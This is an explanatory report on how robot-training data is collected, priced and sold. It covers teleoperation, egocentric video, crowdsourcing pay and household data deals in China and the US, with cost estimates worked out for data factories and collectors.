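# How markets for embodied interaction data shape what physical AI systems learn

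## What robots learn from and why the data has to be bought

Physical AI systems perceive and act in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm or a humanoid. For a long time, robotics researchers trained a separate control program for each robot, task and room. In the past four years, many have moved to general models that learn from large collections of examples, much as language models learn from text. These examples, called embodied interaction data, are recordings of a person or robot acting on physical objects. Very little of this data existed before developers wanted it, so companies now pay people to make it. Some steer robots by remote control, and others wear head-mounted cameras while they sew, cook or tidy.

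### From recording to behaviour

The usual training method is imitation learning, in which a model learns to output the actions that demonstrators took in similar situations. For example, a person might steer a two-armed robot through folding a shirt while a computer records the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the person's latest command many times a second. One complete attempt is called a trajectory. During training, the model receives the images and joint positions from each recorded moment and produces a command, and an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the difference between that command and the person's. No one writes rules for folding, and the model isn't given the demonstrator's reasons, so training treats a clumsy grip or a needless pause as just as correct as the fold itself.

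Small errors are the method's old weakness. If the robot grips the hem a centimetre too far in, the cloth hangs in a shape that no demonstrator had to deal with, and the next action is likely to be worse. Most recent models for handling objects therefore output a short run of future actions at once, a "chunk", which reduces the build-up of error. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a model as

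$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

Here $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the written instruction, $q_t$ for the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, and $A_t$ for the next $H$ actions. The model $\pi$ gives the probability of those actions given the images, instruction and state.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy $\pi$ built from a vision-language model, which has already learned from web images and text what a sleeve looks like and what "fold" means. Developers train that model further to output movements as numbers, such as target angles for the joints, or the position and tilt of the gripper and how far it should open. Most recent VLAs have between three and seven billion parameters, which is small by the standards of language models.

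Such numbers make sense only for a particular embodiment, meaning a body with its own joints, hands and sensors. Developers therefore train in stages. Pretraining on broad data from many people, places and machines teaches the model how hands and objects generally move. Post-training on a much smaller set of data from the target robot and task then adapts the model to that robot's joints and cameras. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes one example, EgoScale, whose developers pretrained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person human video. They then trained it on about 50 hours of human recordings, made with gloves and with wrist cameras placed as on the robot, and about 4 hours of data from the robot itself, before training it on individual tasks. The model also adapted to a different, three-fingered hand with large gains. However, the main robot hand moved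 much like a human one, so a robot with simple pincers might need a larger share of its own data.

A developer who follows this recipe wants thousands of hours of cheap, varied human recording and a few hours of exact robot recording. Zheng, in *Embodied AI Adopts New Training Data Model*, reports from a Chinese industry conference in July 2026 that developers are moving toward this mix. Ding Zhezhang, co-founder of the data company IO-AI Tech, told Zheng that a typical training set used to be 80 to 90 percent simulation, and that a newer approach uses about 80 percent human data for pretraining and 20 percent robot data for fine-tuning. Ding sells human data, but NVIDIA, a large buyer, has also increased its use of human video. It pretrained its open model GR00T 1.7 on about 32,000 hours of real demonstrations and first-person human video, plus about 8,000 hours of simulation. For GR00T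 2, released on 9 November 2026, it used more than 400,000 hours of first-person human video, according to the reporter 易 (2026) in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

### One shirt, five kinds of recording

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu et al., 2026) arranges the sources of training data as a pyramid. Data near the base is plentiful but further from a robot's own actions. Toward the top, it becomes closer to what a robot needs in order to act and more expensive to produce. Data on a single task, such as folding a shirt, looks quite different at each level.

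In teleoperation, a person controls the robot in real time, often with virtual-reality controllers or by moving a pair of small "leader" arms that the robot's arms copy. The recording holds the images, the joint positions, the commands and the motion that followed. Command and motion can differ, for example when a seam in the cloth stops the gripper short of its target. Touch is usually missing. Only nine of the 44 real-robot datasets that Ye and colleagues tabulate include it. A force sensor at the wrist fills only part of the gap, because it measures the total force and not how each fingertip presses on the cloth. The same robot can execute the recorded actions directly, but another robot may not be able to, even if the file format matches. The Open X-Embodiment collection, which pools data from 22 types of robot, converts actions to a common list of seven numbers, but the Physical Intelligence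 Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) points out in *Physical AI* that the same list can still produce different motions on different robots.

Hand-held grippers let people record demonstrations without a robot. With a device such as UMI (Universal Manipulation Interface), a person folds a shirt using robot-style pincers that carry a camera, and the device logs the path of the pincers and how wide they open. It records no joint angles, because there is no robot arm, and most designs omit force, though some newer ones add force or touch sensors. The data transfers fairly well because many robot arms can carry similar pincers, provided the arm can reach each recorded position. *HIL-UMI* (2026) cites work in which post-training on hand-held data alone came close to the results of teleoperation. However, *EgoLive* (2026) notes that a person holding pincers cannot show what ten fingers do. Motion-capture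 gloves and other wearable rigs capture finger movements and can add touch, but they introduce other errors. Soft touch sensors in a glove respond to the bending of the hand as well as to contact, so the glove may register a light touch on fabric late or miss it.

Egocentric video comes from a camera on the head or body and shows the wearer's own hands at work. For the shirt, it captures the order of the folds, how the hands find the shoulders, and the variety of real shirts on real beds. It contains no robot commands and no forces. The fingers also hide the cloth where they pinch it, a persistent problem with such footage that *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026) describes. Software can estimate each finger's position from the images, but *Physical AI* classes such estimates as "action proxies", which do not establish that a given robot could make the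 movement. The video therefore transfers poorly to a robot without further data, which is why *HubEgo-100K* (2026), a video dataset of skilled work, places its footage in the broad base layer of training.

Logs from working robots record the same signals as teleoperation, except that the robot chooses the actions instead of an operator. They also record failures, which skilled demonstrators seldom produce. If a collar slips and a supervisor takes control to rescue the fold, the log keeps the whole sequence. Ye and colleagues review clothes-folding experiments on the PrimeBot household data in which extra expert demonstrations brought smaller and smaller gains, while human corrections at points of failure kept helping. But most of a working robot's hours are routine, and a robot that folds only T-shirts well will log mainly T-shirts. The data is specific to the robot that made it and transfers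 to others no better than teleoperation data does. It is also scarce, because few robots are at work. *一台机器人身上的万亿级大生意* (2026), from the state broadcaster's finance channel 央视财经, puts it at the tip of the data pyramid, above teleoperation.

Simulation replaces the shirt with a computer model of one. A physics engine supplies exact commands, contact points and forces, and can run huge numbers of attempts in parallel. The developers of Qwen-VLA, a recent model, used 7.2 million simulated trajectories. Engineers can also swap in a model of another robot and generate the folds again. But the engine only calculates the forces, and cloth bends, sticks and slides in ways that are hard to model, so a fold that works in simulation may fail on a real shirt.

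*AoE*, a paper on collecting video with ordinary smartphones, estimates that equipment for each collector costs more than $50,000 for teleoperation, $300 to $800 for hand-held grippers, more than $2,000 for headsets and motion-capture gloves, and less than $20 for a mount that holds a phone the collector already owns. The phone mount is the paper's own design, so the comparison favours it, and the figures leave out wages and processing. Even so, teleoperation equipment costs more than a thousand times as much as the mount, which explains much of the shift from collecting data with robots to collecting it with cameras.

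### Why the web does not supply it

A language model can learn from scraped text because the text contains what the model has to output. If a sentence is cut off after the fifth word, the sixth word is the right answer. An online video of someone folding a shirt shows where the cloth goes, but it doesn't contain the motor commands and finger pressure that would move a robot's hands the same way. The footage is also often blurred and shot from shifting viewpoints.

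Kadam and Parsa summarise tests of the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ in which web data mainly helped the robot with objects missing from its robot data. Web data had no statistically significant effect on overall task success, whereas data from other robots and other environments mattered for performance in unfamiliar homes. Web images can therefore help a robot recognise an unusual shirt, but someone still has to record how to fold it.

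Makers of self-driving cars faced a similar shortage, but they could get data from the cars their customers drove. Xie Chen, head of the simulation company Guanglun Intelligence, makes this comparison in *The Second Half of Embodied AI* (2026), an article by the Chinese car-industry news service Gasgoo. Robot makers have no fleet of that size to collect data from.

Nobody knows how much data would be enough. Gasgoo repeats an industry estimate that 500,000 hours of high-quality real-world data existed worldwide in early 2026, against a supposed need of 10 million. The target is based on an analogy with large language models. Gao Jiyang, head of the robot company Xinghaitu, converted the amount of text behind those models into hours of physical activity and got a range of 1 to 10 million. No experiment has found a threshold in that range. The supply estimate is just as uncertain. By September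 2026 one Chinese company, Mifeng, said it had produced more than a million hours, though whether those hours would count as "high-quality" depends on who assesses them.

### Who makes, moves and buys the recordings

易 divides the Chinese trade in egocentric video into three tiers. Device makers sell head cameras, smart glasses and motion trackers. Data-service firms find the workplaces, recruit collectors, and clean and label the footage. Robot companies and model developers buy the result. Smaller contractors and labour agencies operate between the data-service firms and the people wearing the cameras, and an order may pass through several of them before it reaches a factory floor. Workers and software must cut the video into steps, reconstruct hand positions and synchronise the sensor data. This processing can cost three to five times as much as the collection, according to *具身智能的数据困境，不只在数量*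 (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

Few companies stay in one tier. Mifeng, which grew out of the robot maker AgiBot, makes recording devices, runs a platform for gig workers and sells the data. Its customers include laboratories at Tencent and Ant Group. At the end of August 2026 it delivered its 20,000th set of devices to the retailer JD.com. An executive there described JD.com as a buyer and collector of data and an owner of the places where it is collected, according to the Securities Times (证券时报) report *具身智能存巨大数据缺口*. At a Shenzhen trade fair in late November, the same Huxiu reporter found that robot companies that need data for their own models were selling collection devices to universities and to one another (易, 2026, *在中国科技第一展，看见具身企业的数据焦虑*). Staff of one touch-sensor maker said most of its revenue now came from data.

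The technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) counted 97 Chinese companies and platforms in the embodied data business in July 2026 (*近百名玩家涌入具身数据*, 2026). Seventy collect data and 27 supply tools and infrastructure. Of the 22 that rely on teleoperation alone, 13 are state-owned platforms, which can more easily pay for robots, buildings and staff. Public money also goes into robot training sites. By the end of June 2026, China had more than 70 in operation and 46 more under construction or in planning. In September the government recognised "data collector" as a type of job.

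Buyers are far fewer than this activity suggests. The Huxiu article *帮机器人“搞数据”* (July 2026) says that only a few dozen Chinese customers can buy data regularly and at scale. It adds that most data companies earn only a few million yuan a year, and that robot makers could cut their purchases sharply if they built their own collection teams. Investors have been more willing to spend than customers. QbitAI found that 15 independent data companies raised about 4.47 billion yuan in the year to 1 July 2026.

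### How large the market is

Zheshang Securities, a Chinese brokerage, estimated on 28 October 2026 that embodied data collection in China would be worth 2.1 billion yuan in 2026. In its middle scenario, the market grows to 19.3 billion yuan in 2027 and 174.1 billion in 2030, more than 80 times the 2026 figure. Egocentric video makes up 102.8 billion of the 2030 total. The forecast assumes that demand will rise steeply while the price per hour of data falls. 易, who reports the figures, notes that there is no authoritative count of what buyers spend on egocentric data today.

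Other market estimates are hard to reconcile with Zheshang's. The research firm IDC put China's market for data services for all kinds of AI at 6.26 billion yuan in 2025 and expects 7.83 billion in 2026. Zheshang's 2030 figure for embodied data alone is 22 times IDC's 2026 figure. QYResearch, another market-research firm, values data-collection "factories" worldwide at $753 million in 2024 and $6.75 billion in 2031. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, its global figure for 2024 is more than double Zheshang's figure for China in 2026, but its global figure for 2031 is little more than a quarter of Zheshang's figure for China in 2030. The firms are plainly counting different things. For example, a company that records its own workers for its own model may appear in one total and not in another.

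The figure of 2.1 billion yuan for 2026 is plausible as an order of magnitude. A hundred sellers taking in a few million yuan each would total less than a billion, so the rest would have to come from a few large contracts or from companies' spending on their own data collection. There is no comparable support in present sales for the 2030 figure.

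## What an hour of robot data costs to make and sells for

The size of the whole market is uncertain, but hourly prices are easier to find. In November 2026, 易 found that data recorded without a robot, for example with a head camera or hand-held gripper, sold in China for about 100 to 300 yuan an hour ($14 to $43 at seven yuan to the dollar). Teleoperated data sold for about 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour ($71 to $143). Both ranges come from a reporter's enquiries in the trade, and there is little to check them against. When the newsletter Inside China's Machine published *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* in July 2026, it was still waiting for a Chinese company filing that stated an hourly price.

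American sellers disclose even less. One exception is Encord, a San Francisco company whose staff steer robot arms through chores in a mock home. It charges clients up to $1,000 an hour for training data, according to *How to train your robot, over and over* (Christopher, 2026), published in the Los Angeles Times in May. That is about seven times the top of the Chinese range for teleoperation. Higher wages in California presumably explain part of the gap. However, $1,000 is the maximum, and Christopher doesn't say how much labelling the price includes or whether the client gets exclusive rights.

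The American evidence on egocentric video consists of volumes and revenues. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, a startup that pays gig workers to wear its cameras, says its customers include three of the top five AI laboratories. The company withheld their names, citing non-disclosure agreements, and the article gives no price. Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley seller of similar footage, went from $1 million to $250 million in annualised revenue within a year, according to TMTPost's *对话Maxinsights* (November 2026). At the top Chinese price of 300 yuan an hour, $250 million would pay for almost six million hours, so the company either sells on a very large scale or charges more than Chinese sellers do.

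### Rebuilding the cost of a teleoperated hour

The amount of usable data a robot yields in a day is the main factor in whether 500 to 1,000 yuan covers the cost of a teleoperated hour. Chinese companies don't report this amount, but *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* estimates it for the robot maker AgiBot from a research paper and press reports of visits to its data factory.

Factories report their output in clips and buyers count in hours, so the first step is to convert between them. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (Team AgiBot-World, 2025) describes an open dataset of 1,001,552 clips, or trajectories, totaling 2,976.4 hours, which AgiBot recorded with about 100 two-armed robots. The clips average 10.7 seconds each, or about 336 to the hour.

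The second step is to estimate a collector's daily output. A reporter who visited the factory in June 2025 watched a collector at a mock drinks shop who made about 200 clips a day. At 10.7 seconds each, that is about 36 minutes of data from a shift of 7.5 to 9.5 hours. Collectors spend most of the shift resetting the scene and repeating failed attempts. At the drinks station, the collector moved the items after every take and changed the style of cup and bag after every ten. Fernando Flores, an Encord collector whom Christopher interviewed, steers robot arms to pour a mug of coffee, then tips the coffee back into the pot by hand and starts again. If the robot spills, he deletes the attempt.

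The factory as a whole was far less productive than that station. An AgiBot executive told the same reporter that the factory had made more than a million clips since opening in September 2024. Over about nine months, that is some 3,700 clips a day, or 37 clips (6.6 minutes of data) for each of 100 robots.

The remaining inputs are wages and the price of the robot. AgiBot staffs each robot with at least one collector, and the newsletter puts the wage at 21 to 26 yuan per hour of the shift. It takes the price of the robot from another company, Leju, whose stock-market prospectus gives an average of 308,100 yuan for the humanoids it sold in 2025. Spread over three years, that is 281 yuan a day, whether or not the robot is working. The cost of a usable hour is then

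$$C = \frac{60}{m}\,(s\,w + d)$$

where $m$ is the number of usable minutes per robot per day, $s$ the length of the shift in hours, $w$ the hourly wage and $d$ the robot's daily loss of value. The expression in brackets comes to about 440 to 530 yuan, and the robot accounts for more than half of it. At 36 minutes a day, an hour of data takes 1.7 robot-days and costs about 740 to 890 yuan. At 6.6 minutes a day, it takes 9.1 robot-days and costs about 3,990 to 4,800 yuan.

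The lower cost estimate is in the upper part of the range of selling prices, and the higher one is four to five times the top of that range. Neither includes labelling, quality checks, rent or management. Chen Yishi, head of the robot company Joyful Embodied, told China Daily (2026) that each robot in continuous use creates about three technical jobs, in labelling, algorithms and maintenance. If that is typical, the wages left out of these estimates could exceed the collector's wages.

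### How well the estimate holds up

The higher estimate uses the wrong dates. AgiBot (2025) released the 2,976.4-hour dataset on 1 March 2025, so the factory had its million clips after about six months, not nine. With this correction, the average rises to 55 clips, or 9.9 minutes, per robot per day, and the cost falls to about 2,700 to 3,200 yuan per hour of data.

The factory was also new and may not have had 100 robots from the start. If it averaged 50 over those six months, each robot produced twice as much and an hour cost about 1,300 to 1,600 yuan. The newsletter also assumes that a collector is on full pay beside every robot, even those that are broken or waiting for a new scene. A manager would probably move those collectors to other stations, so the labour cost per usable hour would stay close to the busy station's 265 to 416 yuan, and only the cost of the idle robots would rise.

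Most of the output figures come from press reports, and the figures conflict. A visitor in February 2025 reported that AgiBot's factory was making just over a thousand clips a day. At that rate it would have had fewer than 200,000 by the end of the month, yet the company released a million on 1 March. Either the visitor came in an unusually slow period or the company was counting longer recordings as single clips.

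Clip length is uncertain for a similar reason. Team AgiBot-World gives totals that imply an average of 10.7 seconds, but also writes that trajectories typically last about 30 seconds and that most run from 30 to 60. These figures can't both describe the same clips, because if more than half lasted at least 30 seconds, the average would be above 15. The million may be a count of short segments cut from longer recordings. The newsletter found one other source that gives both units, a listing on a data exchange in Jiangsu province with 25,000 clips of about ten seconds each, so the shorter length isn't implausible. But if the reporter at the drinks station was counting 30-second recordings, the station produced 100 minutes of data a day, and each hour of data cost only 260 to 320 yuan. The corrected factory average would stay the same, because it can be calculated directly from the 2,976.4 hours.

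| Assumption about output | Usable minutes per robot per day | Cost per usable hour (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Busy station, 200 clips of 30 seconds | 100 | 260–320 |
| Busy station, 200 clips of 10.7 seconds | 36 | 740–890 |
| Factory average, 50 robots over six months | 20 | 1,300–1,600 |
| Factory average, 100 robots over six months | 9.9 | 2,700–3,200 |
| Factory average, 100 robots over nine months | 6.6 | 3,990–4,800 |

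The robot's price is another borrowed number, since AgiBot builds its own robots and doesn't pay Leju's selling price. A robot might also last five years, which would cut the busy station's cost to about 550 to 700 yuan. But the calculation spreads the price over a full year, as if the robot is used every day. If it is used 300 days a year, its cost per working day rises from 281 to 342 yuan.

*What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* concludes that Chinese data factories may be selling below cost. That is plausible, but the evidence is inconclusive. If the factory averaged 50 robots over six months and paid no staff for idle robots, an hour costs about 1,100 to 1,300 yuan, which is still above the selling price. If the robots also last five years, the cost falls to roughly 780 to 930 yuan, which is within the range of selling prices but excludes the costs omitted from the estimate.

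The wide gap between a busy station and an average robot is easier to believe. Google's earlier RT-1 project used 13 robots for 17 months to record about 130,000 trajectories. If its clips were as long as AgiBot's, that is only about three and a half minutes of data per robot per day. RT-1 was a research project and its clips may have been longer, but its robots, too, spent most of their time not producing data. Business plans that multiply a good station's output by the number of robots are therefore likely to be far too optimistic.

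Joyful Embodied plans to run each robot around the clock. Three shifts at the busy station's rate would cut the robot cost per hour of data from 473 yuan to about 158, but the labour cost would stay the same. The total would then be about 420 to 570 yuan an hour, if the robots could withstand the extra use.

Public money also helps explain how a centre can keep selling at these prices. Local governments ordered more than 1 billion yuan of data-collection robots in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *The "Data Thirst" of Embodied Intelligence, Is There a Solution?*. A centre that receives its robots from a city government doesn't have to earn back their price. At the busy station's rate, it would have to cover only 265 to 416 yuan of labour per hour, plus overheads, and could make money at 500 yuan. Robot makers are paid however few hours their buyers later record. Data-collection buyers accounted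 for 44.94 percent of the revenue from Leju's main humanoid in 2025.

### Three counts of the same hour

So far an "hour" has meant an hour of finished data, but 易 explains that in practice there are three counts: the hours a collector records, the hours the platform accepts, and the hours the customer finally accepts. Each is smaller than the one before. In October 2026, the reporter spent about 30 minutes wiping tables and doing similar chores for a crowdsourcing platform, which accepted 20-odd minutes of the recording and paid less than 10 yuan.

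Platforms reject footage in which something blocks the lens, the wearer moves incorrectly or the task is incomplete. Collectors lose the pay for that footage if the platform pays by the accepted hour, but an employer that pays by time worked bears the loss itself. The garment factory that 易 describes pays in this way, giving its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan for each hour they wear a camera. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* describes a training site in Shandong that falls in between. Its collectors work about 7.5 hours and have to reach a daily quota of accepted time. A 30-second take counts as 30 seconds toward the quota if it meets the standard, and as nothing if it fails.

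When a customer returns a batch because the hand movements are incomplete or the task is wrong, the data company bears the loss, having already paid for the collectors, devices and processing. Robot makers told Yicai in September 2026 that the quality of the data they are offered is inconsistent (*China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, 2026), so returns are probably common, but none of these data companies publishes its return rate.

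The difference between a collector's wage and the selling price is a poor guide to profit, because the company can't sell every hour it pays for and has other expenses. Suppose collectors record 100 hours, the platform accepts 70, and the customer accepts 80 percent of those, or 56. If collectors receive 20 yuan for each hour the platform accepts, they earn 1,400 yuan, which is 14 yuan per hour recorded and 25 yuan per hour sold. If the company also spends 100 yuan on each of the 70 hours for devices, supervision and checking, that adds 125 yuan per hour sold.

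A contract can move these losses from one party to another. *Egocentric Data Collection for Robotics*, a guide by the American vendor Claru, advises buyers to confirm in advance the "accepted-volume definition", meaning what counts as a delivered hour. Claru checks that the video shows the right task, the camera is steady and the activity is complete. A buyer who also needs accurate finger positions would have to write that into the contract, or pay for hours that pass the vendor's checks but are of little use.

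Some of the data goes to waste even after delivery. Potter's understanding, in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), is that only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful for training. One reason is that recordings can contain too much idle time. When AgiBot's researchers trained a model on a small batch of such demonstrations, the robot paused for a long time before moving. The team changed its instructions to collectors and began cutting idle frames from the recordings. Cutting frames also reduces the number of usable hours, so a seller who leaves the pauses in can deliver more hours of worse data.

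Companies that announce large volumes often count different things. Claru reports more than 344,000 accepted hours from over 31,000 people, about 11 hours each. Memories.ai counts recorded hours, and told Shao that its network produced more than a million in the first month of a trial. The robot company Figure counts uploaded clips, and reports 37.5 million by October 2026. Converting one of these totals into another requires an acceptance rate and, for Figure's, an average clip length.

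### What a collector earns on a crowdsourcing platform

AgiBot's offshoot Mifeng runs the platform that 易 tried. When Mifeng announced it in August 2026, staff told reporters that it would pay 45 yuan an hour. By October, it paid a basic rate of 20 yuan per accepted hour, plus a bonus of 0, 20, 23 or 25 yuan an hour depending on how much accepted time the collector had built up that day. Collectors earned the advertised 45 yuan only with the highest bonus.

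Collectors also rent the camera. The MEgo View headset cost 19 yuan a day during a promotion and about 39 yuan otherwise, with a minimum rental of one week. A day's net income is

$$N = a\,h\,(20 + b) - r$$

where $h$ is the number of hours recorded, $a$ the share that the platform accepts, $b$ the bonus per accepted hour and $r$ the rent. This assumes that the bonus applies to all of the day's accepted hours.

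At 70 percent acceptance, close to what the reporter achieved, a collector on basic pay earns 14 yuan per recorded hour. Covering a day's rent takes about 1.4 recorded hours at the promotional rate and 2.8 at the normal rate. Occasional work is harder to justify because the minimum rental is a week, which costs 133 or 273 yuan. The collector needs 9.5 or 19.5 recorded hours to earn that back, even if they film on only two days.

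A collector who records for a full eight-hour day ends up with 5.6 accepted hours. On basic pay, the collector keeps 73 to 93 yuan after rent, or 9 to 12 yuan per recorded hour. With the top bonus, this rises to 213 to 233 yuan, or 27 to 29 yuan per recorded hour. The bonus therefore affects earnings much more than the rent does, and the platform's scheme strongly favours people who film for long stretches. These figures don't account for time spent setting up, uploading and waiting for tasks.

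In other arrangements, the company pays for the equipment. The Standard's *China’s embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* reports that Chinese firms offer recruits around 20 yuan an hour or 200 yuan a day to record with hand-held grippers, which the firms supply. Staff jobs can pay more. In *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots* (Hu, 2026), a collector at Shanxi Boyue Technology who films in homes, hotels and parks says the job usually pays 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month. That would be 30 to 35 yuan an hour for a 200-hour month. The wage isn't typical, because this collector is among the best in the team and makes over 200 clips on a good day. But it suggests that the 21 to 26 yuan in the AgiBot calculation may be too low for people who can keep up the pace of AgiBot's busiest station.

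### Why processing seems to cost more than the finished data

EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (22 October 2026) cites an industry expert who told the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of egocentric video costs about 100 yuan to capture and another 500 to 700 to prepare for robot training. The total is 600 to 800 yuan, while this type of data sells for 100 to 300, according to 易.

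The two sets of figures probably describe different products. 易 notes that some customers buy raw video for large-scale pretraining, while others want precise movements in a structured format. Raw video needs little more than cleaning and basic checks, and a seller who captures it for 100 yuan can profit at 200. For precise movements, the seller must also pay for hand reconstruction and labelling. Software does part of this work, but Rick Zhuang, a product director at NVIDIA, told Shao that human review is essential when hands make subtle movements, when something partly hides an object or when it is unclear where one action ends and the next begins. Those moments are common in manual work. Fully processed video could reasonably sell for well above 300 yuan, though neither report gives a price for it.

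Resale may also explain some of the difference. A company that sells the same recording to several customers can charge each less than the recording cost to make. At 200 yuan a copy, three or four sales would cover a cost of 600 to 800 yuan. Footage made to order, however, has to cover its whole cost in one sale. ChinaTalk found that buyers may specify the lighting, the background and particular movements, and that exclusive terms can prevent the seller from offering the recordings to anyone else. Vendors have little bargaining power to refuse such terms.

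Some companies may be losing money. In July 2026, the founder of an egocentric-data company said no more than five firms in that business were profitable (*Leiphone's 对话 EgoScale 创始人*). The founder counted their own company among the five, and so had an interest in the claim. One firm that 易 visited, which sells devices and software as well as data, said it broke even in 2025 but gave no accounts.

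The processing estimate comes from one unnamed person and has passed through two publications. It is somewhat higher than 智东西's ratio of three to five times the cost of collection, which would put processing at 300 to 500 yuan on a capture cost of 100 yuan. Together, the two estimates put a fully processed hour of human video at 400 to 800 yuan. The top of that range overlaps with the 740 to 890 yuan for an hour from AgiBot's busy station, which also includes the robot's exact commands. Egocentric video is clearly cheaper than teleoperation when a developer can use it nearly raw. Much of the saving disappears if the developer needs accurate hand movements, unless software can take over more of the processing.

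## What households and home workers get for their data

Ten thousand recordings of someone picking up a cup in the same room are much less useful for training a general model than one recording from each of 10,000 kitchens, shops and warehouses. The Beijing News article *机器人开始向更多人类买数据* (张晓慧, 2026) uses this comparison to explain why robot companies now recruit ordinary people. No data factory can build 10,000 kitchens, so developers have to persuade households to let in a camera or a robot. Some offer cash, others offer free housework, and one company charges households $20,000 for the robot that does the recording.

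### Filming chores by the hour

The retailer JD.com has the most ambitious data-collection plan in China. In April 2026 it announced that it would gather 10 million hours of video of people in real settings within two years, with up to 600,000 participants, 易 reports. It has designed its own recording device, JoyEgoCam, and is extending collection from logistics and shops to residential communities and homes. If all 600,000 took part, each would need to supply only about 17 hours on average, so the plan depends more on reaching many people and places than on long shifts.

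Collectors would earn 200 million yuan for those 10 million hours at 20 yuan an hour, the basic rate on Mifeng's crowdsourcing platform. The same hours would sell for 1 to 3 billion yuan at November's prices, although the costs of devices, checking and rejected footage would use up much of the difference. JD.com's numbers are targets. The American startup Memories.ai told Shao that it has an even tighter target of more than 10 million hours by March 2027.

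Twenty yuan is a little under $3. For similar work, Shift, a platform run by the German company MicroAGI, offers Americans $20 an hour plus bonuses, according to Moneywise's *A startup says it will clean New Yorkers' homes for free*. They wear a camera while they cook, clean or make repairs. In *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, Hadid (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR in October that people across India also film household tasks for pay. A developer that only wants many hours of footage of hands at work therefore has a strong reason to recruit where wages are low.

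Mifeng assigns the tasks and pays only for footage that passes review. If 70 percent passes, its basic rate comes to 14 yuan per recorded hour, before camera rent. Many people who sign up may not keep going. In a month-long trial of the platform, 20,000 registered users made a total of about 13,000 submissions, according to figures quoted by 张.

Pay for filming ordinary chores could also fall. Yao Maoqing, Mifeng's chairman and chief executive, said that there is already too much clothes-folding data and that customers now want data on plumbing, car repair, hairdressing and manicures. Yi likewise expects tougher price competition for footage of common housework and higher prices for complex or rare tasks. Plumbers could benefit from that change, while parents who film themselves doing laundry have to compete with the many other people who can do the same.

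### Figure's Index app

Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, first tried to buy data from vendors but found they couldn't supply the volume, variety and quality it needed for its Helix models. It then built its own app, tested it quietly for four months and released it publicly as Index in late August 2026, according to 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026). Contributors earn rewards by filming themselves at work or doing housework. They can also use the app to hire a gig worker, who comes to their home and records the chores.

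At launch, Figure had, by its own count, 16 million clips from 108 countries, 264,000 downloads and 44,000 contributors active each week. By October its founder, Brett Adcock, had reported 37.5 million clips, 112 countries and more than 1.26 million downloads. Figure says that 1,000 hours of footage contain an average of 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments. That is less than nine hours per environment, so a household's value to Figure may drop quickly once it has filmed its usual chores.

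Figure had paid contributors $15 million by the launch, or about 94 cents a clip. Pay per hour of video can be roughly estimated from the upload rate, which in August was about 30 minutes of new video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. If uploads had run at that rate for all four months of the test, contributors would have supplied about 5.2 million hours and earned about $2.90 for each. Uploads presumably grew during the test, so the real total was smaller and the average pay higher. The average also doesn't show any differences between countries.

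Figure's staff and software filter the clips, check them for cheating, remove duplicates, rebalance the collection and add labels. The app gives contributors feedback to help them improve their next recordings. A contributor to Index deals directly with the company that will use the footage, whereas a Chinese garment worker may be several contractors away from the buyer. However, Figure sets the price and decides what counts as a good clip, and a contributor who disagrees can do little except stop filming.

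### Free cleaning in exchange for the footage

On 28 May 2026, Shift began offering New Yorkers free apartment cleaning. The cleaners wear head-mounted cameras, and appointments last about two hours, according to Cleanfax's *AI Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning for Data*. The cleaners scrub bathrooms, mop floors, organise kitchens and do light decluttering. MicroAGI sells anonymised data to AI laboratories and uses some of it in its own research. The day after the launch, Shift's US general manager, Harry Kilberg, spoke of "thousands and thousands of bookings", as quoted in Semafor's *AI startup offers free home cleaning to train robots* (2026).

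Shift's FAQ tells customers that "more challenging cleaning environments can be especially useful", a line that Tom's Guide's *This AI startup is offering New Yorkers free house cleaning* (2026) highlights. This is milder than Shift's reputation for preferring dirty homes, and it doesn't promise to put the messiest applicants first. Cleaners may also refuse any task they aren't comfortable with. The interest in mess makes sense because a cleaner in a cluttered kitchen has to sort, stack and scrape dozens of different things, while a tidy kitchen yields mostly footage of wiping.

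Shift promises to blur faces, names, screens, identity cards, papers and phones. Moneywise warns that blurring can fail and that someone else could buy the data if the company went out of business. Customers also give Shift their address, phone number and entry instructions, so the company knows whose home it filmed even if nobody could tell from the video. Gizmodo's *A Company Will Clean Your Nasty Apartment For Free* notes that Shift's FAQ doesn't appear to explain how a household could later have its footage removed from the training data. Shift's terms of service also disclaim responsibility for theft, injury or damage during a visit. Shift describes the cleaners as independent professionals vetted by its partners.

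HUMXN (2026), an American data company, announced in October that it would pay for plumbing, electrical work, heating and air-conditioning service, duct cleaning and carpet cleaning for qualifying homeowners in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami. These services are close to the skilled jobs Yao's customers are asking for. They also cost homeowners far more than mopping, so households may find the offer harder to turn down.

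### Paying for the robot that records

1X, a Norwegian-American company, charges households $20,000 for its humanoid robot NEO, or $499 a month on subscription. Pre-orders opened in October 2025 with a $200 deposit and delivery expected in 2026, as Coacci (2025) reported in Fortune. In July 2026, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, still expected NEO to reach American homes only toward the end of the year. On 25 October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра (2026), in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры*, announced that humanoids had finally arrived in people's apartments, and described NEO as on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. It is unclear, however, how many customers had one at home by early December.

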